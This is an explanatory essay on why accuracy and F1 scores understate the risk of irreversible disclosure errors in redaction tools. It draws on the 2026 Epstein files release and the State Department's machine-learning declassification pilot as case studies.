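# Why headline accuracy misstates risk when one kind of error cannot be undone: redaction and disclosure as a test case

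## What does an accuracy figure count, and what does it leave out?

To redact a record is to remove or mask its sensitive parts before sharing it. Courts take children's names out of judgments, hospitals remove patients' details from notes before researchers see them, and government agencies black out passages in files they release under freedom of information laws. In fiscal year 2025, US federal agencies assessed 824,767 requests against the exemptions in the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) and answered about three quarters of them with a partial release, according to the Department of Justice's *2025 Annual FOIA Report Summary* (2026). Personal privacy exemptions made up about 61% of those the agencies cited.

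Officials have traditionally read every page themselves, which is slow and tiring. Developers now offer AI systems that suggest which passages to mask, or that mask them outright. A common measure of how often such a system goes wrong is its accuracy, the share of all its decisions that were correct. Accuracy counts a name left readable by mistake and a date masked needlessly as one error each, even though their consequences can be very different.

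### Four outcomes

A redaction system either masks each item in a record or leaves it readable. An item can be a word, a sentence or a whole document, and the choice of unit affects every figure that follows. Each item is also either sensitive or harmless, as judged by human reviewers or under a written rule, so there are four possible outcomes.

| | System masks the item | System leaves the item readable |
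|---|---|---|
| **Item is sensitive** | Correct redaction (true positive, TP) | Miss (false negative, FN) |
| **Item is harmless** | Over-redaction (false positive, FP) | Correct release (true negative, TN) |

Nearly every score that developers report for a redaction tool comes from these four counts. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Performance metrics in machine learning*, derive 22 measures from them. Five are enough here:

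- **Base rate** = (TP + FN) / all items. This is the share of items that are truly sensitive.
- **Accuracy** = (TP + TN) / all items.
- **Recall** = TP / (TP + FN). This is the share of sensitive items that the system catches; one minus recall is the miss rate.
- **Precision** = TP / (TP + FP). This is the share of masked items that were truly sensitive.
- **F1** = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), the harmonic mean of the two. In counts, it equals 2TP / (2TP + FN + FP).

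Recall and precision correspond roughly to the two aims of redaction. According to *Neural Text Sanitization with Privacy Risk Indicators* (Papadopoulou, Lison and colleagues, 2023), high recall protects privacy because the system masks most of what needs masking, while high precision keeps the text useful because the system leaves the rest alone.

### Two systems with the same accuracy

In an invented collection of 100,000 items, 1,000 are sensitive. System A misses 10 of the sensitive items and over-redacts 490 harmless ones. System B misses 490 sensitive items and over-redacts 10 harmless ones. For comparison, a third system masks nothing.

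| | Misses | Over-redactions | Accuracy | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 10 | 490 | 99.5% | 99% | 67% | 0.80 |
| System B | 490 | 10 | 99.5% | 51% | 98% | 0.67 |
| Mask nothing | 1,000 | 0 | 99.0% | 0% | undefined | 0 |

A and B each make 500 mistakes, so their accuracy is the same, but B leaves 49 times as many sensitive items readable. A system that redacts nothing would score 99%, half a percentage point lower than both.

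Accuracy is a weighted average of recall and the share of harmless items that the system correctly leaves readable. The base rate sets the weights, so when 1% of items are sensitive, recall gets only 1% of the weight. Raising recall from 51% to 99% then adds less than half a percentage point to accuracy, and a small increase in over-redaction would cancel that gain. A system that masks nothing scores one minus the base rate, which would be 99.9% if only one item in a thousand were sensitive.

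Accuracy can also rank a worse system above a better one. Baygin and colleagues constructed a test of 10,000 cases, 100 of which a detector should flag. A screening model that found 80 of the 100 but raised 495 false alarms was 94.9% accurate, while a rule that never flagged anything was 99.0% accurate.

Accuracy is still a fair summary when the two kinds of error matter equally. A reader who also knows the number of items, the base rate and the recall can reconstruct all four cells of the table, but can't do so when a developer publishes the accuracy alone.

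### Why F1 does not solve the problem

F1 is the usual remedy, and it fixes one fault of accuracy. Its formula leaves out correct releases, so a system can't score high simply because most text is harmless. A system that masks nothing scores zero. F1 even ranks system A above system B.

That last result is partly a coincidence, because A and B make the same total number of errors. If B's developers cut its misses from 490 to 300 and changed nothing else, its F1 would rise to 0.82, above A's 0.80. B would still leave thirty times as many sensitive items readable as A does.

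F1 gives precision and recall equal weight, so swapping their values doesn't change it. A system with precision of 0.99 and recall of 0.90 has an F1 of about 0.94, and so does one with precision of 0.90 and recall of 0.99. On 1,000 sensitive items, the first system leaves 100 readable and redacts about 9 harmless ones, while the second leaves 10 readable and redacts 110 harmless ones. Someone named in the file would strongly prefer the second system.

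*To Redact, or not to Redact?* (Larooij and Graus, 2026) tested how well language models identify "deliberative" sentences, the internal advice and opinion that US agencies may withhold under FOIA. The test used 4,502 sentences from Clinton White House papers, of which human annotators had marked 1,291 as deliberative. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a commercial Google model, reached an F1 of 0.644 with a few hard examples in its instructions. Qwen3.5 9B, a model small enough for an agency to run on its own hardware, reached 0.646 with hard examples and a request to reason in steps. Despite the nearly identical F1 scores, recall was 0.637 for Gemini and 0.800 for Qwen, so Gemini missed roughly 470 deliberative sentences and Qwen 260. Accuracy, calculated from the same figures, is a worse guide than F1 because it is higher for the set-up that misses more, at about 80% for Gemini and 75% for Qwen.

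Tuning a system for F1 can do damage of its own. Most classifiers give each item a score and flag it when the score passes a threshold, which the operator can move. Baygin and colleagues compared five ways of choosing the threshold for one simulated classifier, on 2,000 test cases with 200 positives. The threshold chosen to maximise F1 did produce the highest F1, and the lowest recall of the five: it missed 44 of the 200. A threshold chosen to keep recall at 95% or more missed 10, in exchange for about 280 extra false alarms. Which of those is the better bargain depends on how many false alarms one miss is worth, and F1 has no place to enter that number. (Cost-weighted metrics do.)

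F1 and precision are also hard to compare between tests because both change with the base rate, the share of positives in the test set. Baygin and colleagues held a classifier's recall at 80% and its false-alarm rate at 10%, and varied only the base rate. When positives fell from half the cases to one in a thousand, precision fell from 0.889 to 0.008 and F1 from 0.842 to 0.016. A developer who tests on documents unusually dense with names will therefore report higher precision than a customer will get on ordinary files. Recall doesn't change with the base rate as long as the sensitive items are equally hard to spot.

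Precision alone is a poor headline figure for a redaction tool because it doesn't count the sensitive items the tool misses. A tool that correctly masked one name in a thousand-page file and missed all the others would have perfect precision. In *Domain Agnostic Text Redaction from Natural Language Rules Using Instruction Tuning*, Arunagiri, Khan and colleagues (2026) advertise "high redaction precision" in their abstract. From this and a test of whether another model could guess the masked text, they conclude that their tool suits legal discovery and medical records. Later in the paper, they report recall, with the tool redacting over 95% of sensitive instances. Close to one in twenty could still be readable, and they warn that a single missed token can amount to a privacy breach.

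### Costly errors and irreversible errors

The complaint that misses deserve more weight combines two separate ideas. A task has **asymmetric harm** when one kind of error does far more damage than the other. An **irreversible error** is one whose harm can't be undone by correcting the record afterwards.

Serious errors are often irreversible, but an error can be one without the other. An agency that wrongly blacks out the findings of a safety inspection may do serious damage, but it can still publish them later. If it forgets to mask a press officer's office telephone number, it cannot take back the disclosure, but probably no one is worse off. A buyer of redaction software should worry about errors that are both serious and irreversible, such as revealing a witness's name or a patient's diagnosis.

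Papadopoulou and colleagues argue that missing an identifier in a personal record is worse than masking too much, because over-masking slightly reduces the text's usefulness, while a single miss can leave the person identifiable and defeat the purpose of masking. Larooij and Graus take the same view of government files, but their claim is more open to argument because their material is policy advice, and some people would rather have too much of that in public than too little. How much worse a miss is than an over-redaction depends on what the record contains, but whether a miss can be undone depends more on how copies spread than on anyone's values.

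When an agency puts a file on its website, readers download it, search engines index it, journalists quote it and web archives save copies. The agency can replace its own copy within minutes but not the others, and announcing the mistake shows people where to look. The US Justice Department's release of its files on the financier Jeffrey Epstein is the best-known recent example of redactions failing in public.

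American courts have distinguished between reversible and irreversible harm for decades. In 1979 a lower court ordered the FBI to give the *Providence Journal* documents from an illegal wiretap on the business premises of Raymond L. S. Patriarca. The FBI and Patriarca asked for a pause while they appealed, and Judge Campbell (1979), in *Providence Journal Company v. Federal Bureau of Investigation*, granted it. Campbell wrote that confidentiality would be "lost for all time" once the FBI surrendered the documents, whereas a pause merely "postpones the moment of disclosure". Because the two harms were so unequal, the FBI and Patriarca only had to show that their appeal raised serious questions, not that they were certain to win. A later episode suggests how little a court can do once information has been published. In 1985 Raymond J. Patriarca sued to stop the same newspaper from spreading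 information about him. The paper published despite a temporary restraining order, and in 1988 lawyers argued before the Supreme Court over whether that was criminal contempt.

*Executive Order 13526* (Obama, 2009), which governs state secrets, contains a similar concession. It lets an agency reclassify information that it has properly released only if several conditions are met. One is that the agency can reasonably recover the information "without bringing undue attention" to it. This will rarely be possible for a document on a public website.

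A redaction is different because the agency keeps the original text and can be ordered to release it. The Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel hears appeals from people whom US agencies have refused classified records. The National Archives' *Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel (ISCAP) Mandatory Declassification Review (MDR) Forum* (2019), a set of slides, reports that the panel ruled on 3,168 documents between 1996 and 2019. The panel declassified 998 in full and 1,367 in part, and upheld the agency's decision on 803. It therefore released at least some withheld text in about three quarters of the documents. That share is not an error rate for classification in general, because it covers only documents that people cared enough about to appeal, and because information can become less sensitive while an appeal is pending.

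A withheld document may come out very late. The Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel (ISCAP) decided 24 appeals in fiscal year 2019, when 1,286 were waiting. In August 2026 it released 38 documents dating from 1950 to 1975 under appeal 2008-026, according to *ISCAP Appeals 2015-053, 2012-132, & 2013-026*, a page from the Information Security Oversight Office, which supports the panel. Ordinary FOIA appeals are faster, averaging about 94 days in fiscal year 2025 according to the Department of Justice, although the backlog more than doubled that year, to 11,652. The department's summary does not give the share of appeals that succeeded, so it shows only that people can appeal and how long appeals take.

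Over-redaction is not always reversible, because information released after the trial or election it bore on may be useless by then. It also does harm in other ways. A miss, such as a name left unredacted, becomes irreversible only when the record is released. If a clerk reads the system's output first and spots the name, fixing the error takes a few seconds. The same recall can therefore be tolerable in a tool that drafts redactions for a careful reviewer and unacceptable in one that publishes without review.

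## How have redactions failed in practice?

Sensitive information has leaked from published records in four main ways. Reviewers missed an item, masked it but left the text in the file, masked one copy but not another, or masked every copy but left enough context for readers to work out what was missing. Better detection prevents only some of these failures.

### Four causes

The simplest failure is overlooking an item. The Justice Department's files on Epstein, a convicted sex offender who died in 2019, include a 2008 email between federal prosecutors about which victims they needed to contact. When the department published the email on 30 January 2026, it masked ten of the names but left one in the middle of the list readable. In a document from 2016, only one name in a long list of victims was masked. The Wall Street Journal described both in an article that the Greek newspaper To Vima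 republished.

In other cases the reviewer finds the right passage, but the mask covers the text without removing it. During the Federal Trade Commission's antitrust trial against Meta, which opened in April 2025, Meta's lawyers released slides with black boxes over other companies' confidential business information. The text was still in the files, and reporters could read it. The Verge reported that lawyers for Apple, Google and Snap complained, and that Apple's lawyer said Apple might no longer be able to trust Meta with its internal information. Meta's lawyers had correctly identified what to hide but failed to remove it when they produced the files, so a better detector of confidential text would not have helped them.

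A reviewer can also mark the right passage but fail to save the redaction. Pam Bondi, the attorney general when the Epstein files came out, told Congress about a reviewer who worked very long hours and did this, according to Wichita Liberty's *Former AG Pam Bondi Grilled on Epstein Files*, an AI-assisted summary of her interview. The summary also lists a batch of Epstein documents from December 2025 in which readers could bypass some of the redactions.

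Large collections hold many copies of the same material, and a reviewer may mask a detail in one copy but not in another. DW's *Epstein files* (2026), an investigation by the German international broadcaster, describes a recorded call to an official hotline from someone with information about Epstein's abuse. In one version, the department had bleeped out the caller's telephone number but not the name. Another version in the same dataset included both the full name and the contact details. Masking can also be inconsistent within a single document. In the transcript of one survivor's testimony, the department masked her name until the last page, where a lawyer thanks her by name.

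Finally, a reviewer can mask every copy of a name and still reveal who the person is. In October 2020 a federal court in New York unsealed a deposition by Ghislaine Maxwell, Epstein's associate, with many names blacked out. Reporters at Slate worked out several of them from clues in the transcript's index. Earlier, in August 2006, the internet company AOL published about 20 million search queries from some 650,000 users, replacing each user's name with a number. The New York Times identified one user, a woman in Georgia, from the places and surnames in her searches. These details were quasi-identifiers, which identify a person only in combination, whereas a direct identifier such as a full name does so by itself.

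Tests of redaction tools commonly compare the passages a tool flags with those human annotators flagged. Such a test would score the four failures very differently.

| Cause | Case | How the test would count it |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer overlooks the item | Name in the 2008 email, released January 2026 | A miss |
| Text stays in the file under the mask | Meta's trial slides, April 2025 | A correct redaction |
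| Reviewer masks one copy and not another | Hotline recording in the Epstein files, reported July 2026 | One correct redaction and one miss |
| Readers infer the item from what remains | Maxwell deposition, October 2020 | A correct redaction |

A tool could therefore have a recall of 100% and still produce slides like Meta's. Recall for the hotline caller's number would be 50%, although the number is as public as it would be if both recordings contained it.

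### How the department prepared the Epstein files

The Epstein release combined several of these failures. President Trump signed the Epstein Files Transparency Act on 19 November 2025. The act gave the attorney general 30 days, until 19 December, to publish the Justice Department's records on Epstein, and allowed redactions only on limited grounds, according to *Phang v. Blanche* (2026), The Dispute Index's account of a lawsuit over the release. It also required the department to redact victims' identities.

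The department had many of those identities in writing. On 4 December, Brad Edwards and Brittany Henderson, lawyers who represent Epstein's victims, gave it a list of 350 names so that reviewers could mask them. The department also kept its own confidential list. The House Oversight Committee's *Final Bondi Transcript* (2026) records a 29 May interview in which a committee lawyer pointed Bondi to the review protocol, which told reviewers to redact every name on the department's list. Bondi said she believed that victims or their lawyers had contributed to the list, and that it kept growing during the review. Each time new names arrived, reviewers had to search for them in documents they had already finished. A reviewer who followed the list correctly in December could still have left a name readable that was on the list by January.

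Todd Blanche, then deputy attorney general, supervised the work. Bondi testified that he drew on more than 500 lawyers from the National Security Division and federal prosecutors' offices around the country. Many also had other duties. They worked through Christmas and New Year, some until one or two in the morning. The department had collected about 6 million pages, partly because it had searched so broadly that it picked up an entire case about a different person called Epstein. If 500 lawyers had divided those pages equally, each would have had 12,000 to read, or about 170 a day from the signing of the act to the January release. Some pages were duplicates, which would have reduced the workload, but a second round of review would have added to it.

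The protocol for this work was a nine-page memorandum dated 4 January 2026, more than two weeks after the legal deadline. Rye (2026), in *The Justice Department Wrote Down How to Make the Epstein Files Disappear*, a highly critical commentary, quotes its instructions. Reviewers gave each document one of five tags, according to whether it was relevant, irrelevant, a duplicate and so on. If it was irrelevant, they moved on without redacting anything. This saves time and is safe as long as irrelevant documents stay unpublished. But a document wrongly tagged irrelevant can be left with no redactions at all, so anyone who later corrects the tag has to remember to redact the document too.

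### What came out on 30 January

On 30 January 2026 the department published the largest of its 12 datasets. This brought the total to more than 3 million pages, over 2,000 videos and 180,000 images, according to the Associated Press' *House Oversight Committee criticizes Trump administration over release of Epstein records* (2026).

Edwards said the lawyers told the department about exposed names within an hour. On the Sunday, the Wall Street Journal checked the full names of 47 victims and found 43 of them unredacted. Several appeared more than 100 times. More than two dozen belonged to women who had been minors when Epstein abused them, and many of the 43 women had never spoken publicly. The names came up in the department's keyword search, along with details such as home addresses that made the women easy to trace. One woman who had testified against Maxwell found a picture of her driving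 licence in the files.

According to Wichita Liberty, Representative Dave Min said during Bondi's interview that the department's release had also included nude photographs of survivors, some of them minors, and Bondi attributed this to human error. A search for names would not have found those photographs, so a person or a program had to check every image.

Edwards and Henderson said they were alarmed that the department had not run a basic keyword search for victims' names to check its own work. The criticism is strong because the Journal found the failures with little more than a list of names and the department's search box. A search would have missed misspelled names, handwriting and recordings, and someone would have had to sort through false hits for common names. But it should have caught any of the 43 names that were on the department's list.

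At first the department left much of the correction to the victims. Edwards said it expected them to search the files, find each place where their details appeared and send in the links. Some had to send more than 100. On 2 February a department lawyer told a federal court that "human or technical error" was among the causes of the exposures, and the department said it had withdrawn several thousand documents and media files. By then Edwards and Henderson had asked the judges in the Epstein and Maxwell cases to order that the whole website be taken offline and the files then be searched in full against the victim list, under an independent supervisor.

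Many more files disappeared in the following days. DW's reporters finished downloading the archive in mid-February and compared their copy with one that a volunteer preservation project had made in the first days of the release. They used hashes, short digital fingerprints that change if a document does. More than 500,000 files had gone. These can't all be counted as redaction errors, because the department may have removed files for other reasons, and some came back after a few days. Other files kept their names but changed in size. The reporters opened these and found new redactions in some and added information in others.

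In a November report on the government's handling of the Epstein case, the House Oversight Committee's Republican majority criticised "deficient redactions" that exposed victims' information. It also relayed complaints that the Justice Department had hidden too much elsewhere. The Associated Press reported that a lawyer for some of the victims had counted thousands of missing redactions and nearly 100 exposed names. The department said it had already addressed the committee's recommendations, according to The Dispute Index's *House Oversight Epstein report* (2026).

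The committee thought the cause was "presumably" speed. That is a good explanation for a tired lawyer masking ten names and missing an eleventh, but a less convincing one for the lack of a final search. Searching for 350 names takes far less time than reading 6 million pages, and the department had already missed its deadline by six weeks.

### Was the error rate 0.001%?

Two days after the release, Blanche defended it on television. He said the department corrected errors as soon as it heard of them and that they affected "about .001% of all the materials" (Scanlan, 2026, *Deputy AG Blanche defends Epstein files release as survivors slam administration*). He also said errors were to be expected in a review of this size.

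The department put the size of the release at about 3.5 million pages, so Blanche's figure of 0.001% would mean 35 pages in total. That seems too low, because some victims each had to send in more than 100 links to files that named them. The mismatch is worse if we count files instead of pages. DW had downloaded more than 800,000 files by mid-February, and 0.001% of that is eight.

Blanche may have meant only the errors reported by that Sunday. That count would be a minimum that depended on how quickly victims could search 3 million pages. Even so, it would not fit the reports Edwards described the same weekend, or the several thousand items the department reported to the court a day later.

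In her May interview, Bondi said she believed Blanche had put the error rate at about 1%, a thousand times the figure above.

| Error rate | Pages affected, out of 3.5 million |
|---|---|
| 0.001%, Blanche on 1 February | 35 |
| 0.1% | 3,500 |
| 1%, as Bondi recalled it on 29 May | 35,000 |

Nobody in the department gave the middle figure. The table includes it because people often confuse 0.001, which is 0.1%, with 0.001%, and because 3,500 pages would be much closer to what the department withdrew. That explanation is only a guess, and Bondi may have misremembered. Two of the department's most senior officials gave figures that differed by a factor of a thousand, and neither described a count to support their figure.

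The statistic would be misleading even if the count were correct, because it also has the wrong denominator. Suppose the department had made errors on only 35 pages, each naming a different woman. The error rate would be exactly 0.001%, and 35 women would have lost their anonymity. If the 43 women whose names the Journal found had each been exposed on one page, the rate would still round to 0.001%. Most of the 3.5 million pages presumably contained no victim's name, so the department could hardly have exposed one there. Counting those pages as successes has the same effect as counting correct releases in an accuracy figure.

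A victim would want to know how many people the department protected out of all those it had promised to protect. The Journal checked 47 names and found 43 of them readable, a failure rate of 91% per person. The department's recall on those 47 people was at most 9%, and would be lower if some of the other four women do not appear in the files at all.

The 91% should not be applied to every victim, because the article does not explain how the reporters chose their 47 names. They may have started with women who feature prominently in the case, whose names would occur more often and so offer more chances for a mistake. A cautious estimate would assume that the Journal checked every name that leaked, which would mean the department exposed 43 of the 350 people on the lawyers' list, or 12%. In July 2025 the department and the FBI had put the total number of victims at more than 1,000, which would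 make the share about 4%. With the lawyers' later figure of nearly 100 exposed names, the share would be close to 28% of the 350 or 10% of the 1,000.

These estimates are far apart, and a proper audit would narrow the range. But even by the lowest estimate, the government published the names of about one in 25 victims after promising to hide them, which a reader would be unlikely to guess from "0.001%".

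In the same interview, Bondi judged the release both by individual exposures and by its overall error rate. She told the House Oversight Committee that "if one victim's name is inadvertently released, that's a failure", but also that Blanche had managed a "Herculean task" with "very little error" (Charalambous, Hill and Parkinson, 2026, *Bondi invoked privilege, declined to answer questions about interactions with Trump*). Both statements can be sincere, since a small share of a very large number of pages can include many names. A standard of no exposed names may be unattainable for a release of this size, particularly with a 30-day deadline. If so, the honest course is to say before publication how many people the release is likely to expose, so that Congress can decide whether the deadline is worth it. Bondi said that she and most of her office had feared such exposures because of the volume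 and the timetable.

### What stayed public

Six months after the release, the files on the department's own website still identified survivors, witnesses and informants. DW's reporters spent months going through thousands of documents and found dozens that contained these people's names, faces, email addresses or other details. The survivor whose name appears on the last page of her testimony was still identifiable when DW published its findings on 30 July 2026. The reporters sent the department examples but received no reply.

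DW did not check a random sample, so its count of "dozens" is a minimum and can't be used to estimate the archive's error rate. Not every example breached the act. The hotline caller seems to have been a witness or informant, and DW noted that the department had apparently not given such people the protection it gave victims. A caller with information about sexual abuse might still reasonably have expected that protection.

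DW's reporters, too, found the recordings difficult to check. After removing duplicates, they had more than 150 audio files, which they asked forensic audio researchers at the Fraunhofer Institute for Digital Media Technology in Germany to compare. The researchers looked for traces of editing, some of them inaudible, to establish which recordings were altered versions of others. They found that the style of redaction varied from file to file and that the department had left in a lot of personal information. This suggests a practical weakness in the review, because a text search can find a name in every copy of an email within seconds but will not find it in two recordings unless someone has transcribed both.

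The volunteers' copy of the release was on GitHub, a public site for sharing code and data, so anyone could have read what the department had withdrawn. Within the first weekend, media outlets and influencers on X were publishing women's names. Some women who had worked as Epstein's assistants said people were sharing emails in which they thanked him or expressed affection, without realising that the writers were victims. The women say he demanded these expressions of thanks and affection.

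Plaintiffs in a California lawsuit allege that the Justice Department published identifying information about more than 100 Epstein survivors, and that Google and xAI, the AI company founded by Elon Musk, continue to republish it. All three defendants have asked the court to throw out the claims, arguing that the disclosure was not wilful, according to Law360's *DOJ Says Revealing Epstein Survivor IDs Wasn't Intentional*.

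Survivors have described harassment, humiliation and physical threats since the release. One told lawmakers in May, four months after the department published her details, "I cannot live without looking over my shoulder". Nobody has measured how many of the exposed women have had such experiences, or how much of the harm came from this release rather than earlier publicity. But these accounts show that, for at least some of the women, the harm continued long after the department began withdrawing files.

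In July several members of Congress introduced a second Epstein Files Transparency Act, which would let survivors and state governments sue the Justice Department for violating the first. The bill might make the department more careful next time and give survivors some redress.

### What software did the reviewers use?

The evidence does not support treating the Epstein files as an example of AI redaction going wrong. Katie Phang, a lawyer and journalist, sued Blanche in April 2026 over missed deadlines, improper redactions and withheld records. In November, the Justice Department filed a declaration in that lawsuit naming Everlaw, a platform for reviewing legal documents, as the software it had used. Everlaw offers generative AI tools, but it was unclear whether reviewers had used them for the excerpts that Phang discussed, according to Raw Story's *DOJ's 'egregious' Jeffrey Epstein redactions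 flagged by legal expert* (2026).

Phang (2026) went further, writing in a post on 20 November that Blanche "admits the DOJ used AI software to redact & withhold documents". The department used Everlaw, which can fairly be called AI software because it includes AI features, but that does not show that an AI model decided what to mask. A law firm can use the platform only to read, tag and black out documents by hand.

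It is unclear whether the declaration was sworn. Raw Story said it was. The next day, in a commentary hostile to the Justice Department, *DOJ Official REFUSES to Testify UNDER OATH About Epstein File Review Process!*, Legal AF (2026) objected that a declaration by the department's chief information officer was not made under oath or penalty of perjury. The two may be describing the same document.

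Most of what is known about the process suggests that people made the redactions. Bondi described hundreds of lawyers reading documents around the clock, and the protocol told them how to tag each one. The filings also include instructions for applying redactions in batches and for changing or removing them. Batch redaction does not require AI, since a reviewer can simply choose a term and have the program mask every match. But a misspelled name or a wrong setting affects every document in the batch.

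The pattern of errors also does not show whether a person or software made them. A tired lawyer could have masked ten names in an email and missed the eleventh. An AI model could have done the same, as could a batch search if the eleventh woman was not yet on its list. Outsiders would need the platform's log of who or what applied each redaction, and when, to tell these explanations apart.

Some of that may emerge from the lawsuit. Phang said that Judge Emmet Sullivan had ordered the department to produce its administrative record, the documents behind its decisions, by 1 December 2026. The record could show what instructions reviewers had for deciding what to black out. The department disputes that Phang has the right to sue and has appealed against earlier orders in the case, so she may not get everything she asked for.

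The department's independent watchdog, the Office of the Inspector General, announced its own audit in April 2026. The audit's preliminary objective is to evaluate how the department identified, redacted and released the records. The auditors could search the files as they stood on 30 January for everyone on the department's full list of victims, and count how many the department had named. The Journal had to rely on a search box and a list of 47 names.

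## What did 99 per cent accuracy mean in the State Department's declassification test?

Between October 2022 and January 2023, the State Department tested an AI system that sorted old diplomatic cables into those the department could declassify and those it should keep secret. The system's headline accuracy was 98.97%. The department also published the counts behind that figure, which the Justice Department did not do for the error rate it gave for the Epstein files. The full table is in the slides *Piloting Machine Learning for Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Requests* (2023), and readers can use it to calculate how many of the secret cables the system would have released.

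The test is over, and its model is much simpler than current ones. But US agencies are about to rely more heavily on AI, and Dent (2026) warned in *The US government plans to use AI to help redact documents* that they might withhold even more information as a result.

### How the test worked

A cable is an official message between Washington and an embassy or consulate. Under the executive order on state secrets, classified records of lasting historical value are declassified automatically after 25 years unless a reviewer exempts them. The department's reviewers used to read every cable, about 100,000 a year, to decide whether to declassify or exempt it. In the transcript of the Office of Government Information Services' *FOIA Advisory Committee Meeting* (2023), Eric Stein, the official who proposed the test, says reviewers declassified 98 to 99% of what they read and that he wondered why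 the department spent so much labour on the review.

Five data scientists trained a model on decisions that reviewers had made in 2020 and 2021 about cables from 1995 and 1996. The model scored each new cable between 0 and 1, with higher scores for cables that more closely resembled those reviewers had kept secret. The department then marked cables that scored below 0.01 for release and those above 0.90 for withholding, and a person decided the rest. These lopsided thresholds imply that the department considered a wrong release much worse than a wrong withholding.

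The model judged whole cables and did not mask passages within them. *Automating Declassification and FOIA Requests* (Stehle, Gersch and colleagues, 2024), a poster by the department's data team, notes that cables rarely contain personal correspondence and so rarely need redaction. In this test, a miss is an exempt cable that the model marked for release, and the equivalent of over-redaction is a harmless cable that it marked for withholding.

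The team ran the model on 78,023 cables from 1997, which people also reviewed in 2022. The department recorded a conflict wherever the model's decision differed from the human reviewers' decision.

| 1997 cables | Marked for release | Left to people | Marked for withholding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 48,707 | 28,433 | 883 |
| Model agreed with the reviewer | 48,361 | – | 719 |
| Model conflicted with the reviewer | 346 | – | 164 |

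### What the headline leaves out

The model decided 49,590 cables and agreed with the reviewers on 49,080 of them, or 98.97%. That figure leaves out the 28,433 cables the model did not decide, which is reasonable in a measure of its own decisions. But those cables were more than a third of the total and were presumably harder to decide.

The department printed a baseline beside the headline figure. Releasing every cable unread would have been 96.53% accurate, because reviewers had exempted only 3.47% of them. The model therefore looks about 2.4 percentage points better than no review. However, the baseline covers all 78,023 cables, including those the model left to people. Reviewers had exempted 1,065 of the 49,590 cables that the model decided, so releasing all 49,590 would have been 97.85% accurate. On those cables, the model's advantage is 1.1 points.

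The department published neither that corrected baseline nor the following breakdown, which is calculated from its counts. If 3.47% of the 78,023 cables were truly exempt, there were about 2,707 of them.

| What the model did with the exempt cables | Cables | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Marked for release | 346 | 12.8% |
| Left to people | about 1,642 | 60.7% |
| Marked for withholding | 719 | 26.6% |

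The model would have released about one in eight of the cables that reviewers wanted to keep secret. It classified 1,065 of these cables itself and correctly identified 719 as exempt, a recall of 67.5%.

If reviewers had caught every exempt cable in the middle pile, they and the model together would have had a recall of 87.2%. This figure better measures how much secret material would have been released. The 67.5% is more useful for deciding how far to trust the model when nobody checks it.

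The department also reported error rates of 0.71% for the release pile and 18.57% for the withholding pile. Despite its lower rate, the release pile contained more than twice as many errors because it was 55 times as large, and the department could not undo those errors after publication. The rates alone therefore give the misleading impression that the withholding pile was the problem.

Jeffery Charlston, the head of the division that reviews the cables, defended the results in an article for the American Historical Association (2023). He described the 99.29% agreement on releases as "laudable accuracy for anyone", and said the model was overprotective by design because only 81.43% of its decisions to withhold were correct. The counts do not support "overprotective", since the model's decision was to release in two thirds of the 510 conflicts. The design was cautious, however, in sending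 more than a third of the cables, including most of the exempt ones, to people.

### How serious were the 346 conflicts?

A conflict shows only that the model and a reviewer disagreed, and the reviewer may have been wrong. Stein told the advisory committee that his team had assumed the human reviews behind the training data were perfect, "which is of course a risk because nothing's perfect". Charlston wrote that the project was drawing attention to inconsistencies and errors among reviewers.

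The slides do not describe what was in the 346 cables. Some may have contained only an unflattering remark about a minister who had long since retired. But these were the few cables that the reviewers exempted because they thought the contents were still sensitive after 25 years.

The department's better argument is that it may soon be unable to read everything. Charlston expected the annual load to exceed 650,000 cables by 2030, and classified email was growing faster still. Because declassification is automatic, Stehle and colleagues describe a failure to finish by the end of the year as a risk to national security. The law provides for roughly the release of everything unread if reviewers run out of time, so this is a practical baseline as well as a statistical one. The model does well against it. It would have let through 346 exempt cables instead of 2,707, assuming that reviewers caught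 all those in the middle pile.

If the alternative is a full human review, as in 2022, the test can't show which is safer. Reviewers miss things too, but the test counted all their decisions as correct.

Human review was the other safeguard. Charlston said reviewers would confirm every decision to withhold and see every cable that came close to the threshold for withholding, which he called a critical check against mistaken releases. But the 346 cables all scored under 0.01, far below that threshold. Stehle and colleagues report that, for the 1998 cables, reviewers read every cable marked for withholding or left undecided, but only a random sample of those marked for release.

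People were therefore checking all of the reversible errors and only a sample of the irreversible ones. The department had a practical reason, since most of the labour it saved came from not reading the release pile. A 2023 report to the Justice Department, reproduced in the slides, also mentions extra controls to find highly classified or sensitive information. These may have caught some of the worst misses, but the report does not give a number.

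### The 1998 cables

In 2023 the department used the model on 121,536 cables from 1998. The model marked 72,891 for release and 1,427 for withholding, and left 47,218 for people to review. The slide for 1998 follows the layout of the 1997 slide but has question marks in place of the accuracy, the baseline and the error rates. The department had already shown these question marks in June, in slides by Stein (2023), *Using Machine Learning for Document Reviews and Searches*.

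Gio Altamirano Rayo, the department's chief data scientist, explained that there was no error rate because the department was no longer comparing the model with a human reviewer. This problem is common once a system goes into use. The department saves labour by not having people read most of the cables, but without their decisions it can't count the model's misses. If the model had conflicted with reviewers as often as it did in 1997, the 72,891 cables would have included about 518 conflicts.

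The 2024 poster supplies some of the missing figures. Reviewers checked 1,587 of the cables marked for release and agreed with the model on 99.9% of them, which means they found one or two conflicts. At that rate, the full set would have contained roughly 50 to 90 conflicts, far fewer than 518. That estimate may be too low. Charlston described the reviewers as "confirming" the model's results, and if they could see its recommendations, they may have been more likely to agree than the 2022 reviewers, who worked independently.

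After the team retrained the model using the reviewers' corrections, the share of cables it marked for release rose from 60% to 91%, and the share it left for people to decide fell from 39% to 8%. A second check, of 2,037 cables marked for release, found 99.5% agreement, or about ten conflicts.

The department accepted the model's decisions on 80% of the year's cables, about 97,000, virtually all of them for release. If 0.5% of those decisions conflicted with what a reviewer would have decided, nearly 500 cables were affected, although a sample of this size leaves a wide margin of error. That total is close to the 518 estimated from the 1997 test because, although the error rate had fallen, the model was releasing many more cables.

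The poster gives the final accuracy as 99%, plus or minus one percentage point. It also shows that the department exempted 2% of the 1998 cables in total. Releasing all of them unread would therefore have matched the final decisions about 98% of the time, the bottom of the poster's range.

Reviewers checked 405 cables that the retrained model had marked for withholding and agreed with only 58.1% of those decisions, when the team had expected 85%. They would have released the other 170 or so. The team concluded that the reviewers had misread the declassification guidance, and says it resolved the problem by going over the policy with them.

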